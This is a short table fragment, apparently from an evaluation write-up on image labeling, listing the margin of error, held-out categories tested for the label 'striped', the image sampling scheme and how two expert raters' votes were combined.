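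| Margin of error, and what it allows for | 80% ± 8.9 points, allowing for differences between categories but not between experts |
| Held-out categories tested and failed | 0 of 10 failed for "striped"; up to 26% could still fail |
| How the team chose inputs for raters | 180 images per label, sampled within each category, with weights |
| Raters, their error rate and the rule for combining votes | Two experts, 5% error, Bayes' rule with a 5% prior |
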